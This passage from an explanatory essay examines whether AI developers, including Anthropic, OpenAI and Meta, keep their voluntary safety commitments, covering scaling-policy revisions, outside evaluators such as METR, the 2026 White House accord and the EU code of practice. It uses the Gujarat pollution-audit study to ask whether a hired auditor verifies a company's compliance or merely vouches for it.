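Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause training whenever its models' capabilities advanced faster than it could put the required safeguards in place, whatever its rivals did. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent.

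But Anthropic could rewrite the policy, and did so several times. An October 2024 revision let the company lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same level of danger without equivalent ones. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported another change in May 2025. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third, but it released Claude Opus 4 at the third level without defining the fourth as fully as promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated, and the company later pointed out that it had set the capability thresholds for the fourth level. The change appeared in a marked-up PDF on Anthropic's website, but not in the main list of revisions.

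In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the pledge itself, and would no longer pause alone unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. This argument matches both games used earlier, in which a player that holds back alone gets the worst payoff.

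The newsletter Transformer called the change the end of voluntary pauses. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could increase gradually without any single moment alerting anyone. Critics could add that the old pledge was valuable because it did not depend on what anyone else did, and that Anthropic now judges its own lead.

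The new condition also works badly in a close race. Suppose the three leading companies all adopt it and count three months as a significant lead. If they are within a month of one another, none of them will pause, even if all three would like to.

A conditional pledge could help the companies, because each would stop if the others did. By June 2026 Anthropic had offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches had described this as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will", as its *Same Song, New Ticker* recalls. Arithmetic supports the complaint, because if five rivals each had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of one another, the chance that all five would agree is about 33 per cent.

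### OpenAI's right to adjust

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

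A sensible argument for this is that if a rival's model already gives weapon instructions to anyone who asks, OpenAI's refusal prevents little harm and may send customers to the rival. The naval powers wrote escalator clauses for a similar reason, but they had to notify or consult one another before using them, whereas OpenAI decides alone whether a rival's safeguards are comparable.

The clause also ties OpenAI's conduct to that of its least careful competitor. If each of five rivals has a 10 per cent chance of releasing such a system in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent.

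Coggins and colleagues examined what each passage of the framework demands, encourages or merely allows, and used their conclusion as the title of their 2025 paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They found that the framework even lets the chief executive release models with more dangerous capabilities than the ordinary rules permit. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is probably the most useful part of the clause, because staff, customers and regulators could then object. But the promise would not alert them if the company applied its safeguards more loosely without calling it an adjustment.

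### An offer that OpenAI promised to match

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a way to check such promises. Each leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators much the same access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. He wanted governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, without waiting for other developers to do the same.

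Anthropic has already published hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, interprets this as an admission that a long report can be incomplete. On-site evaluators could also see what satellites can't, such as whether a data centre is training a new model.

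Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right" but later added that research was unlikely to slow. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

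Altman's promise was easy to make, but competition for staff may give him a reason to keep it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies become much more interested in those practices after a few conversations. Employees are in one respect a better audience for a promise than voters, because many of them can see whether the company is keeping it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but worries that applicants may praise whichever practices they think Anthropic wants praised.

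### The evaluators' first months

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

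The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it will generally try to share such details when the need is great enough. A person familiar with the companies' dealings told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. Coe and Vaynman found that states face the same trade-off.

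Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic later became more flexible. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose where they limit access.

The group is also very small, at six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He calls the arrangement a pilot and thinks its findings should be weighed accordingly. John Strand, who owns a security company, calls the arrangement the best news he has seen all week.

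In November METR published its first results, which found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Amodei had asked the public to take his word on this subject in September, so an outside measurement was useful. But it was only a mild test of METR's freedom to publish, because a company selling AI loses little when people hear how fast its models improve. A report that Anthropic had broken one of its own safety rules would be a much better test.

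OpenAI's progress is harder to judge. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported in October that OpenAI had also said it would let third parties evaluate its models, but this is a looser promise than one of employee-like access. Thezvi credits both companies with giving evaluators access but concludes that neither has provided everything it promised.

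### A delay with no public dates

On 30 November Amodei announced several new one-sided restraints. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company said it had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues and would wait longer if it was still dissatisfied in January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. After training any model that advances the state of the art, it would wait 14 days before using that model to make future models more capable.

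Anthropic had not proposed any of this as a bargain, so its rivals owed it nothing in return. Outsiders also could not confirm the delay. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts.

The best evidence for the delay is a filing of 26 October in which Anthropic, about to sell shares to the public, told investors that it had chosen to delay training a new model for more than a month. Securities law has nothing to do with AI safety, but it exposes a company that misleads investors in such a filing to lawsuits and penalties. For this reason Tech Trenches, otherwise scathing about the announcement, accepts that Anthropic did delay something.

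It is less clear whether the delay itself hurt Anthropic. Part of its purpose was to protect the model from theft, which a company that cared only about profit would also want. Anthropic released other new models in September and November. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, although index funds were already due to buy them that day. Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June was a stronger signal. Amodei's own estimate is that this probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months.

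The 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require of every leading developer. Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who thinks companies should stop altogether, writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day wait is so inadequate it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that AI, once it is improving itself, might need six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days to that process, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

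An evaluator with access to internal records could probably tell whether Anthropic used a new model during the two weeks. It would be harder to tell whether the company used it for a forbidden purpose, because safety and security research is exempt and the same model could help researchers both test a safeguard and train a better model.

A company that asks for a law is trying to avoid restraining itself alone, because a law would bind its competitors too. In early 2025 Anthropic said that governments needed to enforce openness about companies' safety plans. By June 2026 Amodei was calling for compulsory outside tests and an agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A company risks little by asking for a law that has little chance of passing, and stricter rules might also keep out smaller competitors. But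 Anthropic proposed a waiting period four to six times as long as its own, which it would not have needed to do if it wanted only good publicity.

### How companies kept their promises of 2023

In July 2023 the US government also collected eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including promises to test models before release, protect unreleased models from theft, help outsiders report flaws and publish what their systems can and can't do. Eight more companies joined that September. Apple was the sixteenth to sign, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

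Two years after the first signatures, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues assessed how far the companies had kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they broke the eight commitments into specific criteria and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half.

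The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can copy and run the model. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

These scores measure only what companies disclosed. A company with excellent security would get zero if it never described it, and it may have kept quiet because a detailed description could help a thief. But outsiders could not distinguish it from a company that had done nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies that make public commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify. They also criticize the commitments as too vague. When a company promises to "invest in" security, there is no agreed baseline for measuring the investment.

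### The White House accord of 2026

Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it, though both had signed an earlier pledge in 2023. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the approach as corporate self-policing in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

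The signatories agreed to four layers of controls but gave no dates. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the controls at length. On 3 December, officials met the companies and set some dates, according to a White House statement reported in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

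| Layer | Deadline set in December | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on what models can do and whether they stay within bounds | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What the minimum is |
| Internal team to check the controls | 31 December 2026 | Its size and powers |
| External auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 | Its access and its right to publish |
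| Independent committee of the board | The companies "will aim to" hold a review by 31 January 2027 | Whether anyone else sees the review |

These deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments because outsiders can at least see whether a company has named an auditor by then. They can't yet see what the auditor will examine. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the companies accepted neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. Two companies could therefore both report clean audits even if their auditors checked different things.

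The signatories added that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Unless Congress does so, a company that misses a deadline will not be fined, though it will be embarrassed and may displease the president. Companies that have followed the accord will find it easy to adapt to such a law.

### Meta and the European code

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to fulfil them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act.

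Meta's refusal to sign the code differs from Japan's refusal to join the naval treaty, because the Act applies to Meta either way. When a company in this position says it will obey the law, it adds almost nothing to the duty it already has. It remains free to decide how to obey, and to argue in court that the law requires less than the code does.

The European Commission has less work to do when a company signs the code. Signatories agree to document their models in a standard form, and those with the most advanced models also agree to write a safety framework, report on risks before release and report serious incidents by set deadlines. The Commission can then compare a company's conduct with a text the company has accepted. A company that hasn't signed has to show in some other way that it complies with the law. The Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the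 code's and explain the gaps, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

Suppose officials need 10 working days to review a signatory's standard report and 30 to review a non-signatory's report in its own format. In 300 days, they could review 30 companies that signed or 10 that didn't. Signing therefore makes a company's violations more likely to be detected, even though the penalty is the same. From August 2026 the Act allowed fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever was higher.

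Meta's refusal is weak evidence that it planned to break the law, since a company that meant to obey might also object to the code's details. A year later Meta signed the American accord, which is shorter and vaguer, and no regulator enforces it. Signing the accord but not the European code fits Kaplan's complaint that the code demanded too much, but it fits a general dislike of being checked equally well.

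### Whether a hired auditor verifies or vouches

Most of these pledges ultimately depend on an outside auditor chosen by the company. The auditor verifies compliance if it gathers its own evidence and can publish unfavorable findings. If it relies on the company for evidence and for its next contract, it is mostly vouching. Under the voucher model, there is little reason to believe someone who gains by vouching and loses little by being wrong.

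In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues described an experiment covering 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors whom the plants chose and paid reported that about 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements put the true share at about 59 per cent.

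A clean report from such an auditor was almost no evidence that a plant was keeping to the limit. If the auditors never accused a compliant plant, then out of every 100 plants, 52 violators and 41 compliant plants passed. So 52 of the 93 plants that passed, or 56 per cent, were breaking the limit, barely below the 59 per cent for all plants.

For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then polluted less. If false passes in the example above fell by 80 per cent, a clean report would lower the chance of a violation from 59 to about 20 per cent.

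AI auditors differ from one another mainly in how much they can see and say.

| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Anthropic | Anthropic | Each company |
| What it can see | Most of what a risk assessor on the staff sees | One chapter of a risk report | Not stated |
| Whether it can publish freely | Yes, apart from limited redactions | Only with Anthropic's approval | Not stated |

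SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons. Readers will see only a review that Anthropic has approved, so for them a favourable one will be closer to vouching than to verification, even if SecureBio's scientists do thorough and honest work. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

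METR comes much closer to verifying. Anthropic requires evaluators at this level to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money, which removes the incentive that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. But as in Gujarat, the company picked its own examiner and no second team repeats the work. Evaluators may also be lenient with a company that could withdraw their access. METR's right to complain publicly about redactions gives it some protection, since Anthropic would find it awkward to drop a team that had just accused it of hiding something.

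The signatories of the accord could adopt the rest of the Gujarat design by paying into a common fund, letting someone else assign the auditors, and having a second team check a sample of the results. Each company would then have to open its systems to people it had not chosen, who might examine a competitor the following year. Anthropic won't yet routinely show its models' architecture even to the team it chose.
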